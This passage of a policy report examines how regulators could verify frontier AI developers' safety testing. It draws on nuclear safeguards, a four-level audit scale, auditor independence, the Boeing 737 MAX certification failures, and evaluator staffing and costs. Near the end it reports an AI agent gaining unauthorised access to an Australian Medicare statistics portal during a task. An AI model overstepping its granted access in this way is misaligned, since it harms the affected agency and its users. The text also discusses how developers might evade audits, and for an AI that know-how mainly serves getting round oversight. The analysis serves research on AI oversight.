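Inspectors can more easily check whether a country's declaration is complete when the country shares its records. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 after secretly dismantling six nuclear weapons, and it let inspectors study the historical operating records of its enrichment plants. They compared what the plants could have produced with the remaining stock and concluded that the two were reasonably consistent. An inspector with years of a developer's job logs could check in a similar way whether the developer had disclosed all its tests.

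In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that gives inspectors more information and access. Countries that adopt it must declare nuclear research that involves no nuclear material, the manufacture of important equipment, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit many more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for a building on a site they are already visiting. They can wipe surfaces to check for tiny particles of uranium or plutonium. A country may hide trade secrets from inspectors, for example by covering equipment, as long as they can still find out what they came to check.

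The protocol is voluntary. More than 140 countries have it in force, but Iran stopped applying it in 2021. If a country has full safeguards but not the protocol, the IAEA normally concludes each year at most that *declared* material remained in peaceful use. The IAEA may conclude that *all* material did if the country also has the protocol and there is enough further evidence. An AI regulator could likewise state whether it checked only the tests a developer reported or also looked for others.

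### Why counting works less well for AI

Nuclear accounting works because stolen material is missing from the store. Someone who steals model weights copies them, so an inspector who visited the next day could find every file present, with the right hash. To detect the theft, the inspector would have to rely on records of who opened the files and how much data left the building, which a capable thief would try to alter.

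The chips that run models are easier to count. A developer with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors could account for 99 per cent of them, a secret training run could use at most the remaining 720,000. A secret test would be too small to show up in this count, as it is in the company's bills. Forty attacks of 15.4 hours each, using eight chips at a time, would take about 5,000 chip-hours.

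Physical evidence also lasts longer than digital evidence. Uranium particles can stay on a wall for years after a country has emptied the building, so inspectors who arrive late may still find them. A deleted log may leave no trace unless someone outside the developer's control already has a copy. Waiting for suspicion before sending inspectors, as the world did with Iraq, is therefore riskier with AI.

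AI companies also change faster than nuclear plants. The corrosion at Davis-Besse developed over years, and a reactor changes little from month to month, so a resident inspector has time to learn how the plant normally runs. An AI developer may change its models, tests and monitoring several times in a quarter.

The last difference is legal authority, which governments can grant. NRC inspectors have a legal right to be in the plant, and the NRC can shut it down, while METR's staff work at Anthropic because the company agreed to have them.

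## Relying on private auditors, and the lesson of aircraft certification

A government with few AI experts could let private auditors check developers and take on only the smaller job of checking the auditors. Financial auditing already works this way. Accounting firms audit companies, and in the United States a non-profit board created by Congress inspects the accounting firms and can bar them from the work. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for frontier AI, in which the government would set minimum standards, accredit auditors and punish negligent ones. They doubt that most governments can hire enough specialists or keep pace with developers, and they don't want one institution to hold all the power over AI oversight.

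The regulator would then depend on the auditor as well as the developer. If Tarn, the imaginary developer, left a test out of its report, the auditor would have to notice and be willing to tell the regulator, even if Tarn had chosen the auditor and was paying it.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to describe how much confidence an audit justifies. In January 2026, they estimated when each level would be practical.

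| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it could miss | When practical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; the model's answers, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Any deliberate concealment | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some internal values, samples of test logs, computing records, staff interviews | Carelessness, and favourable results picked from a larger set | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
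| AAL-3, high | Years; weights, detailed logs, constant monitoring, authority to examine anything | Most concealment, and large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, surprise inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Possibly late 2027 |

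The dates for the top two levels depend on large investments that would have had to begin soon after January. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

An AAL-1 auditor would use Tarn's model to attack simulated networks and might well find it more dangerous than Tarn had reported. But the auditor would largely take Tarn's word for which tests it had run. At AAL-2, the auditor would repeat some of Tarn's tests and read samples of its logs. If Tarn had logged 50 tests and the auditor picked ten at random, the auditor would have a one-in-five chance of picking the one that Tarn didn't report. If Tarn had removed that test from the logs, the auditor would probably miss it, because an AAL-2 audit assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone. A regulator that suspects a developer of hiding results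 therefore needs at least AAL-3, which was not yet achievable when the scale was published.

At every level above the first, auditors look beyond a single model. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor can assess one system correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the company. The public version of a model might be well controlled while staff use another version with wider permissions, or a company might protect its public service but leave the servers that store its weights exposed. When a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to assume the worst, as financial auditors may do.

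### Checking a company against its own promises

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood and colleagues, 2025) examines compliance reviews, in which an outsider checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework. Illinois's SB 315 will require this kind of audit from 2028. Compliance reviews are narrower than adequacy reviews, which address the harder question of whether the framework, and the way the company applies it, is good enough to control the risk. By the time the paper came out, Anthropic and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, had committed to commissioning compliance reviews.

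Homewood and colleagues expect such reviews to make companies more likely to keep their promises, and to give staff and outsiders some assurance that they do. The drawbacks are the cost, the chance that secrets leak, and the damage to a company's reputation if the reviewer finds that it has broken a promise.

The paper offers modest and ambitious options for each choice a company has to make, including who conducts the review, what they may see and how much they publish. This makes it easier to start, but a company could choose the modest option every time and truthfully tell the public that an independent reviewer had examined it. A regulator that relies on these reviews should therefore set the minimum itself.

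### Who could do the work, and who would pay

Brundage and colleagues list AI testing organisations, law firms, accounting firms and security companies as possible auditors. Few of them could do the whole job. An accounting firm knows how to trace a figure back to the records behind it, but might not notice that Tarn's token budget was too small for the task. METR would probably notice that, but has much less experience with formal audits. Brundage and colleagues propose that a lead auditor hire specialists and take responsibility for the result.

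At the end of 2025 there was little experience with private audits. Brundage and colleagues counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits to reach AAL-1. METR's embedded team at Anthropic now has far deeper access, but it depends on Anthropic's agreement, whereas an AAL-3 auditor would have the authority to examine anything.

Most outside evaluators have no more access than ordinary customers. Those with more access usually work under confidential contracts negotiated case by case with the developer, who can influence when they test, what they test and what they publish. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations, has a standard, AEF-1, under which evaluators choose their own methods, disclose conflicts of interest and don't accept fees that depend on the result.

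An auditor paid a fixed fee still hopes to be hired again next year. In other industries, rules often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of the firm's fees. A firm specialising in frontier AI would struggle to stay below that because there are so few developers. With five equal clients, each would provide 20 per cent. Many of the people who understand these systems also own shares in the companies that build them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in a company they audit, and they wanted progress by the end of 2026 on ways to pay auditors that don't depend on the companies being audited.

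### When plants could no longer choose their auditors

The clearest evidence that payment matters comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, a state in western India. High-polluting plants there had to hire an outside auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system.

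For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers then visited some plants without warning to repeat the measurements, a practice the researchers call back-checking. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while back-checks put the true figure at 59 per cent. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, whereas honest readings would have been spread widely. Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors can't explain the improvement.

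Plants have more reason to clean up when they can't buy a false report, and Duflo and colleagues found that those under the new system also cut their pollution. The average fall was modest, about 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters cut the most.

The experiment is strong evidence against letting companies choose and pay their own auditors, but it doesn't show which part of the remedy an AI regulator should copy. The researchers changed several things together, so most of the improvement might have come from random assignment or from the back-checks. Pollution is also easier to audit. An engineer can hold an instrument in a chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit, whereas two honest evaluators can get very different results from the same AI model. And Gujarat's auditors mostly seem to have known the truth and hidden it, but an auditor of Tarn could be honest and still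 miss the second network for lack of access.

The small number of AI developers is also a problem. A regulator that oversees hundreds of plants can assign auditors at random and learn which auditors are unreliable. If ten AI developers each had one audit a year and the regulator repeated one in five, it would repeat only two. An auditor who had falsified a single report would have an 80 per cent chance of escaping the check. The regulator should therefore repeat a higher proportion of AI audits, or repeat a small part of every one.

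### How the FAA lets manufacturers check their own aircraft

American aircraft certification delegates even more than Brundage and colleagues propose, because the manufacturer employs the people who check its designs. Before an airline can fly a new aircraft model, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must find that it meets safety standards and decide what extra training pilots need. The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a design. American law has allowed regulators to delegate some of this work since the 1920s, and a 2005 rule expanded the FAA's power to delegate to whole organisations.

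The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, written by an outside panel, explains how the FAA delegates certification work to companies. A company with an authorisation sets up a unit of employees who can make findings and issue certificates for the FAA. When doing this work, they are legally distinct from the company and must act independently of it. The company must give them enough authority and stop its other staff from interfering, and the FAA supervises the unit. Boeing has had an authorisation since 2009.

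The advantage of this arrangement is that these employees know the aircraft, can see confidential designs, and are on site every day. But Boeing pays their salaries, and a delay they cause can cost the company a lot of money.

### What Boeing knew and what reached the FAA

Boeing began developing the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a more efficient Airbus. The MAX's larger engines made the nose pitch up during a sharp turn at high speed. Airline pilots would rarely perform this manoeuvre, but the FAA requires manufacturers to test it. Boeing added software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down.

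At first MCAS could activate only in that manoeuvre, at roughly 0.6 to 0.8 times the speed of sound. Boeing later extended the range down to 0.2, so that it included takeoff and landing speeds. Boeing told the FAA staff judging the safety of the design about the change, but not the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group, which was deciding how much training pilots would need.

In August 2016 that group provisionally chose the cheaper kind of training, which pilots could complete on a computer in a few hours, partly because it believed that MCAS operated only in the rare manoeuvre. Boeing badly wanted to keep this decision because simulator training would cost airlines much more.

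According to facts Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, the MAX's chief technical pilot noticed MCAS activating at low speed in a simulator in November 2016. He told a colleague in a chat message that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Neither of them corrected the group's mistake. Instead, the pilot asked the group to delete MCAS from its report, and it agreed. Airlines' manuals and training materials didn't mention the system either. A jury acquitted the pilot of fraud in 2022.

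A MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157. In both cases a faulty sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly and the pilots couldn't recover.

Boeing also had evidence that pilots might react too slowly. In a 2012 simulator session, a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and described the outcome as "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes a response within four seconds. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, which the committee's Democratic staff wrote in 2020, found that four of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about this result. It found no evidence that any of them told the agency, though no rule required Boeing to share the result. In 2016, another employee who acted for the FAA raised concerns within Boeing about faulty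 sensors and repeated activation, but did not tell the agency. In a company survey that year, 39 per cent of respondents said they perceived "undue pressure".

Meanwhile the FAA was handing over more of the work to Boeing. Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reports that by 2016 the agency had delegated 87 per cent of the certification, including the flight controls. The FAA at first kept the right to review MCAS itself, but delegated the final approval late in the process, according to the Insurance Journal (2020). FAA engineers examined the system in detail only after the first crash.

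### Failures of delegation and failures of disclosure

The FAA's decision to trust Boeing's employees with its work explains only part of what went wrong.

The mistake about pilot training was a failure of disclosure. The FAA's own staff made that decision using what Boeing told them, so Boeing's two pilots could have withheld the same information even if the FAA had never delegated any work. A clear duty to report important changes would have helped, and so would a shared record of what Boeing had told each part of the FAA, since another office already knew about the wider speed range.

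Delegation was more to blame for the weak design review. The FAA's safety staff knew that Boeing had extended MCAS's range, but let Boeing give the final approval. More disclosure would have helped only if someone at the FAA had the time and skill to act on it. Gates (2021), in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*, reports that the FAA's Boeing office had 47 staff, 25 of them engineers and project managers.

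The ten-second test belongs in both categories, because Boeing kept the result to itself and the employees who were supposed to represent the FAA's interests didn't report it to the agency.

Some problems would have remained even with complete disclosure and no delegation. The House Transportation Committee documented cases in which FAA managers overruled the agency's own experts and sided with Boeing. The Senate Commerce Committee found that, while the FAA was deciding whether the MAX could fly again after the crashes, Boeing improperly influenced the agency's simulator tests of pilots' reaction times. A regulator that re-runs a developer's tests should be wary of advice from the developer's staff during testing.

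In 2021 the DOT Office of Inspector General, which audits the FAA's parent department, concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process for the MAX. This is perhaps the most uncomfortable finding for AI auditing, because a compliance review might have found little wrong with the plane. The process didn't deal properly with new technology in an old design, a kind of weakness that an adequacy review checks for.

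If Tarn's auditor signed off the report without opening the logs, the failure would be one of delegation, and stricter rules on auditors' independence and competence could help. If Tarn hid the second network from a diligent auditor, the failure would be one of disclosure, and the remedies would be better records and penalties for Tarn.

### Reform, missing bolts and the return of delegation

Congress addressed both failures in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The act requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including those that can move an aircraft's controls without a pilot's command. It also requires the FAA to approve the individuals who act on the agency's behalf, prohibits a manufacturer's managers from interfering with them, and limits what the FAA can delegate on new and critical design features. The act created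 the outside panel that reviewed Boeing's authorisation.

The panel reported in February 2024 after more than 250 interviews. It found that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had made retaliation less likely, but that it was still possible through decisions about salaries and furloughs. An employee who is legally independent may therefore still worry about pay.

A month earlier, a panel covering an unused exit had blown out of a 737 MAX shortly after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Nobody was seriously hurt. Michigan Public (2024) reports that four bolts meant to secure the panel were missing when the aircraft left the factory. Federal investigators found that workers had removed the panel for a repair without creating the required record, so nothing prompted anyone to check that the bolts had been put back.

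In 2019 the FAA took back from Boeing the job of issuing the final certificate for every new MAX, including this one. The FAA still didn't catch the missing bolts, because the cabin wall covered the place where they belonged and nobody had recorded the work. An AI regulator that took over the final approval of test reports would have the same difficulty with a test that nobody had logged.

The FAA then audited the production line. Boeing failed 33 of 89 product audits, and Spirit AeroSystems, which built the fuselage, failed seven of 13, according to Axios' *Boeing 737 Max production plagued by numerous problems, FAA audit finds* (2024). The auditors also recorded 23 cases in which employees failed to follow processes or lacked proficiency, according to a memo from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024). The audits were thorough enough to find serious problems, but they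 came after the accident. That October, the DOT Office of Inspector General judged the agency's oversight of production ineffective in *FAA’s Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024).

In September 2025 the FAA again let Boeing issue some final certificates, with the company and the agency alternating weeks. FAA (2026) reports that over eight months, production quality was comparable whether Boeing or the agency issued the certificates, and Boeing resumed issuing all certificates for the 737 MAX and the larger 787 on 20 July 2026. The agency still inspects the factories. It has also extended delegation to some certification of pilots and other aviation workers, according to NBAA (2025), a business aviation group.

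The alternating weeks are a useful idea for AI. A regulator could audit some developers' reports itself, leave the others to private auditors, and compare how often each finds problems. The FAA's comparison has limits, though. It covered the end of production, so it offers little evidence on whether Boeing's employees can be trusted to approve a new design. Boeing also knew about the comparison while it was under way.

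### Whether compulsory AI audits are premature

The law firm Cooley (2026) says the Illinois law moves from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring them to show that their processes work. The trade groups that opposed SB 315 thought this was premature without certified auditors and settled standards.

Auditors are scarce, but the law gives firms a reason to train more. Only a few large developers are likely to need one each year, so the market could start small. Legislators also responded to practical complaints. Rewind 93.5 reports that amendments clarified who is qualified to do an audit, what it should include and how auditors must protect company secrets, and delayed the start to 2028. The danger is that developers will have to hire an auditor by then even if no good one is available. Illinois would do better to accept an audit labelled as limited than to let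 a weak one pass as thorough.

The lack of standards is a smaller problem for checking compliance than for judging whether the testing was adequate. An auditor can confirm that Tarn ran the two tests it promised without knowing how dangerous a model must be before releasing it is reckless. Judging whether two tests were enough is much harder, and experts could disagree in good faith. The first audits under SB 315 will mostly check compliance, which is still worth doing.

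The third objection, that auditors will go easy on the companies that pay them, has the best evidence. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers must hire the auditor themselves. The law requires the auditor to be independent, but plants in Gujarat also hired outside auditors, and most of the plants over the particulate limit got a clean report. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen was also an outside auditor when it approved the accounts of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts.

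This is a good argument for changing how Illinois pays for audits, but not for dropping them, because then only the developer's own staff would be checking. The state could assign auditors and pay them from a common fund. SB 315 already makes large developers pay fees towards the cost of running the law, so legislators could expand those fees to pay for audits. Back-checks would be harder to arrange. The state would need a few people who could repeat part of an audit themselves, and Illinois chose private auditors partly because it doesn't have such people.

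## The people, money, computing power and time required

Illinois is not alone in lacking people who can repeat a test of a frontier model. ABC News reported in November 2026 that CAISSI, the American testing centre known until recently as CAISI, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says AISI has almost six times the American centre's budget and more than three times its staff. The budget ratios probably differ because they use different figures for the American budget. IFP, a Washington think tank, calculated in May that the American centre had about $15 million for the fiscal year, counting the $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year federal loan. Both ratios imply that AISI has roughly $80 million to $90 million.

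AISI says it has over 100 technical staff, according to AI Directory's *uk ai security institute model for government ai testing*, so CAISSI probably has a few dozen employees. The British government gave AISI priority access to national supercomputers, while CAISSI has run tests on cloud servers.

The European Commission said in 2025 that its AI Office had more than 125 staff, but they are spread across several units, only one of which is the safety unit. That year it also offered contracts worth about €9 million for outside help evaluating risks such as hacking and loss of control. In California, developers report to an emergency agency that mostly deals with fires, floods and earthquakes. New York's law does not take effect until January 2027. Neither state appears to have published a headcount for this work.

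Older regulators are much larger:

| Body | Staff | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Probably a few dozen (2026) | Congress, plus a temporary federal loan |
| AISI | Over 100 technical staff (2026) | British taxpayers |
| EU AI Office | More than 125, including units that don't work on safety (2025) | EU budget |
| FAA aircraft certification | More than 1,300 (early 2020s) | Mostly taxes, including those on air tickets and fuel |
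| FDA drug centre | Nearly 6,000 before job cuts in 2025 | Company fees cover about two-thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | About 2,800 (2025) | Mostly fees from licence holders |
| IAEA safeguards | Roughly 280 inspectors (mid-2020s) | Member countries |

Even these bodies have trouble filling posts. The Government Accountability Office found that 16 per cent of the FDA's drug-inspector jobs were vacant in June 2024.

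An AI regulator would do better to estimate how many people it needs from the amount of testing it has to do than from the table, because staffing ratios differ widely between agencies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has about 30 employees for every working American reactor, while the IAEA has roughly one inspector for every five nuclear sites it covers.

### An illustration of the staff needed

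Suppose five developers each release six models a year, and eight evaluators spend four weeks on each release. The work would take 5 × 6 × 8 × 4 = 960 person-weeks a year. If each evaluator works 46 weeks a year after leave and holidays, the government would need about 21 evaluators.

That covers only new releases. Each row of the table below adds another kind of work to the rows above it. The assumptions are invented, but the costs use IFP's figures. Each employee costs about $350,000 a year, including benefits and other costs. Overheads add 10 per cent, and on top of that, contractors add 10 per cent and computing adds 8 per cent. The table assumes one support worker for every seven evaluators, which is within IFP's range.

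| Work added | Assumption | Evaluators in total | Yearly cost in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New releases | 30 a year, eight people for four weeks each | 21 | $11 million |
| Updates | Four per release, two people for one week each | 26 | $14 million |
| Internal models | Four per developer, eight people for four weeks each | 40 | $21 million |
| Biology and hacking specialists | Four more people for four weeks on each of the 50 models | 57 | $30 million |
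| Teams inside the companies | Six people at each developer all year | 87 | $45 million |

CAISI may have enough people for the work in the first row, but that work alone would cost more than Congress gives it. The pace seems plausible, since CAISI completed more than 40 evaluations between August 2024 and May 2026, or about 23 a year, although some may have been much smaller than the ones assumed here. The work in the fourth row would cost slightly more than the $27 million the White House requested for the centre for fiscal year 2027. The work in the last row would occupy most of AISI's technical staff, many of whom also do research.

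The illustration leaves out the cost of building the tests, which is probably a serious omission. IFP's plan for a fully equipped American centre budgets $24.6 million for developing tests and standards, and $13.7 million for running tests and monitoring the industry. IFP expects a finished test to last many years before it needs major changes. That looks optimistic for hacking tests, since a model completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network attack, in April 2026 and others soon did too.

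IFP thinks the centre needs $84 million a year, including support staff, computing and its other duties, or $26 million for a minimal version. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a larger centre with its own high-security computers, costing $67 million to $155 million a year plus $155 million to $275 million to set up. The conservative America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* also says the centre lacks proper funding and a basis in law. A House committee advanced a bill in June to provide that legal basis and authorise funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), but Congress would have to provide the money separately.

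The average workload also understates the staff needed in busy weeks. If the 30 releases came at random times, three or more four-week evaluations would be under way at once about 40 per cent of the time. Three evaluations need 24 people, so a staff of 21 would often be too small. To cover every evaluation about 97 per cent of the time, the government would need five teams, or 40 evaluators on duty, just for new releases. In practice, developers often release models within days of each other to compete for attention, which would make the peaks higher.

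### Charging the developers

If the five developers split the $45 million equally, each would pay $9 million a year. California's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so $9 million would be less than 2 per cent of revenue for any developer subject to them. New York's financial regulator, which houses the state's new AI office, already charges the banks and insurers it supervises.

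The fees would be modest by the standards of other industries. In the first row of the table, the government spends about $360,000 on each release. In fiscal year 2026, a company applying to the FDA to sell a new drug generally paid about $4.7 million if its application included clinical data.

But fees can make a regulator dependent on the industry. The FDA renegotiates its drug fees with companies every five years, which gives the companies a regular chance to ask for faster reviews. An AI regulator with only five payers could lose a fifth of its fee income if one developer failed or moved away. A charge for each new model would also give Tarn, the imaginary developer, a reason to call its next model an update. A yearly fee set by law would avoid that problem, as long as the regulator kept the money whatever its tests found.

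### Pay, turnover and secrets

IFP bases its estimate on a salary of $195,200, the top of the main federal pay scale in Washington in 2025. The *Wall Street Journal* reported at the end of that year that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) points out that special hiring rules can help a government recruit faster but don't close a pay gap like this.

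Some researchers will accept less money to do work they think is important, particularly if the job gives them early access to unreleased models. AISI, for example, has recruited people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Khan notes that governments can hardly avoid hiring from developers, because the expertise barely exists elsewhere. A government that hires from them needs rules on conflicts of interest.

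CAISSI has had trouble keeping its leaders. The government hired and fired a director within days in April 2026, and the next one resigned after a few months. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). That would be a large loss for a staff of a few dozen, though the officials might gain influence by working closer to the president's advisers.

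Secrecy further reduces the number of suitable people. To judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a tester has to know which steps are difficult, and governments classify much of that knowledge. Testers therefore need security clearances, which can take many months. They also need classified computers that can run a frontier model, because officials can't send secret questions to a developer's ordinary servers. Khan thinks that staff and classified computing will limit the American centre more than the cost of processing power will, and that other agencies don't yet have a workable way to share their secrets with it.

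Companies can do some of the specialist work for the government. For example, FedScoop reported that Scale built a chemistry test through its partnership with CAISSI. But officials still need the knowledge to judge whether a test covers the right dangers.

### What long tests cost

Khan calls running evaluations comparatively cheap, because testers use a finished model instead of training one. That is true of short tests, but long agent tests could cost far more than the 8 per cent IFP allows for computing, which is about $740,000 a year in the first row of the table. GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on AISI's Zero Energy network had a median cost of $168 each. At that price, a government would spend about $5 million to make 1,000 attempts with each of 30 releases.

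The government also has to pay for analyzing the results. METR and Redwood's investigation at OpenAI used about $400,000 of computing credits. If every release needed that much analysis, the yearly bill would be $12 million, more than everything else in the first row combined. Few releases would need that much, but a regulator should keep money in reserve for those that do. A regulator that accepted free credits from the developer, as METR and Redwood did, would depend on that developer for its ability to investigate.

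The price of a given amount of computing may fall, but testers have tended to use cheaper computing to run longer tests, so the total cost may not fall.

### How many days evaluators get

The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given its staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, compared with several months for earlier ones. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only two months into the work. Other evidence points to windows of days or weeks:

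| Evaluation | Time |
|---|---|
| External tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | A week or less |
| SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra | 15 weekdays |
| EU code of practice, for most evaluations | At least 20 business days |
| US voluntary testing under Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |

The first two rows show how much time evaluators have had so far, which is less than the official documents in the other rows call for.

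The illustration assumes four weeks of testing. If Tarn allowed only one week, the government would need 32 evaluators to put in the same hours on that release. They would probably learn less, because testers often look at the first failures before deciding which tools or prompts to try next, and adding people doesn't remove that step. Forty attacks of 15.4 hours each take nearly 26 days if they run one after another, or less than a day if they all run at once. A developer that limits how many copies of its model the testers can run therefore limits what they can learn in the time available.

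### What happens when time runs out

In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal law that would require the most capable models to undergo government evaluation before release. The evaluators could recommend safeguards but not block a release. If they missed the deadline, even for lack of people or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty.

Khan's main objection is that this requirement would be weakest when the testers were most overloaded. In the illustration, the regulator would be short of evaluators about 40 per cent of the time, so Tarn could avoid a full examination without hiding anything, by releasing its model in a busy month.

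A deadline protects developers from a regulator that never finishes, which matters because models can become outdated within months. Khan suggests giving an overloaded agency a limited extension, so that missing the deadline wouldn't automatically permit the release. Similarly, under American merger law, companies can usually complete a large merger after 30 days unless regulators act, but the regulators can extend the wait by demanding more information.

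Deadlines can affect the quality of safety reviews. The FDA aims to decide on most new drugs within ten months of accepting the application, though a drug isn't automatically approved if the agency is late. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed some of the data. If the finding is right, an AI regulator should track whether its last-minute reviews miss more problems than its other reviews.

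### Which government tests first

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) relays a report that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An official said the aim was to secure American systems before the models went to partners, and gave the reason "Because they're American companies". Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI.

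American officials have a reasonable case for testing first, because if a model can find unknown flaws in government computers, they will want to fix those flaws before more people can use it. But if two governments test in turn, either the release is delayed longer or each government has less time. If a developer allowed four weeks and the Americans used three, AISI would have one. The request also put the country with the much smaller testing institute first, although other American agencies test models too.

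The administration reversed the request within weeks, according to a *Telegraph* report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Britain still has little control over its access, because developers voluntarily let AISI test their models and a request from another government was enough to put that at risk.

### Government testers or a private market

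Khan questions why the United States would build a market of private assessors from nothing when there are only about five frontier developers. Governments usually certify private assessors when there is too much work for officials, as with the many cloud services that American agencies buy. With so few developers, government testers might be faster to set up. They would also have easier access to classified information and would not need the developers' business. The illustration supports this argument, since even its largest version costs only $45 million a year.

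Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a paper for the think tank Third Way, considers verification by a government agency and by private verifiers. An agency has clear authority and easier access to secrets, but it may move too slowly, and a president could misuse its power over releases. Private verifiers might be quicker and better protected from political pressure, but they could end up approving whatever the companies that pay them submit.

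A recent case supports the worry about political pressure. In June, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models without basing the decision on a systematic evaluation, Sexton writes. It acted after another company found a way around one model's safeguards and told officials who had not taken part in earlier testing. The administration later lifted the restrictions without explaining why. But private verifiers might not prevent a repeat. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary would decide what to do.

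A private market also doesn't immediately create more experts. Private firms can offer higher salaries, but at first they will recruit many of the same people the government needs. If CAISSI's best hacking specialist left for a firm that audits Tarn, the country would have no more testing capacity than before, and the government would be less able to check the firm's work.

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for federal law, would have government examiners do all the work at first, then bring in private ones by stages. Once there were enough accredited firms for a particular risk, such as biological weapons, each developer would face two examinations for that risk, one by the government and one by a firm the developer chose. Later, a second firm, assigned by the government, would take over most of the government's examinations. Developers' fees would go through a fund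 run by the regulator. The government would always do some examinations itself and would continue to judge whether each developer's safety framework is good enough.

Governments could also combine public money with outside staff in other ways. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded research centre, which could have more flexibility than an ordinary agency. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that an independent body accredit and fund evaluators, so that companies no longer choose their own. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that the White House may let industry leaders set up their own organisation for safety and security standards, which would be much closer to self-regulation.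 That would bring in expertise quickly, but it would give the companies a large part in deciding what counts as adequate testing.

The choice between public and private testers depends heavily on how much testing there will be. ARI expects governments to run short of capacity before they run short of competence, as the number of developers, internal models and major updates grows. With ten developers instead of five, the largest version of the illustration would need about 174 evaluators. A rich country could probably still afford them, but hiring them at government pay would be much harder. Sexton wants Congress to give CAISI at least $100 million a year whether it chooses public or private testers, because private verifiers would also need a competent government body to set standards and check their work.

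## Finding and punishing false or missing reports

Even a well-staffed regulator will miss some false reports. If Tarn, the imaginary developer, deleted every trace of its second network before an inspector arrived, the regulator could learn of the missing test only from another source, such as an employee, a victim of the model, an outside researcher or another government. Tarn might also have to report an incident that cast doubt on its test results.

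Several incidents in 2026 show how long facts can stay in a company's records before a government learns of them. This evidence is indirect, because none of the incidents has publicly exposed a false test report.

### How governments learned of the 2026 incidents

On 19 June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages released to parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after searching billions of old test and training runs. On 10 September the company emailed a mailbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff saw the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's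 office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

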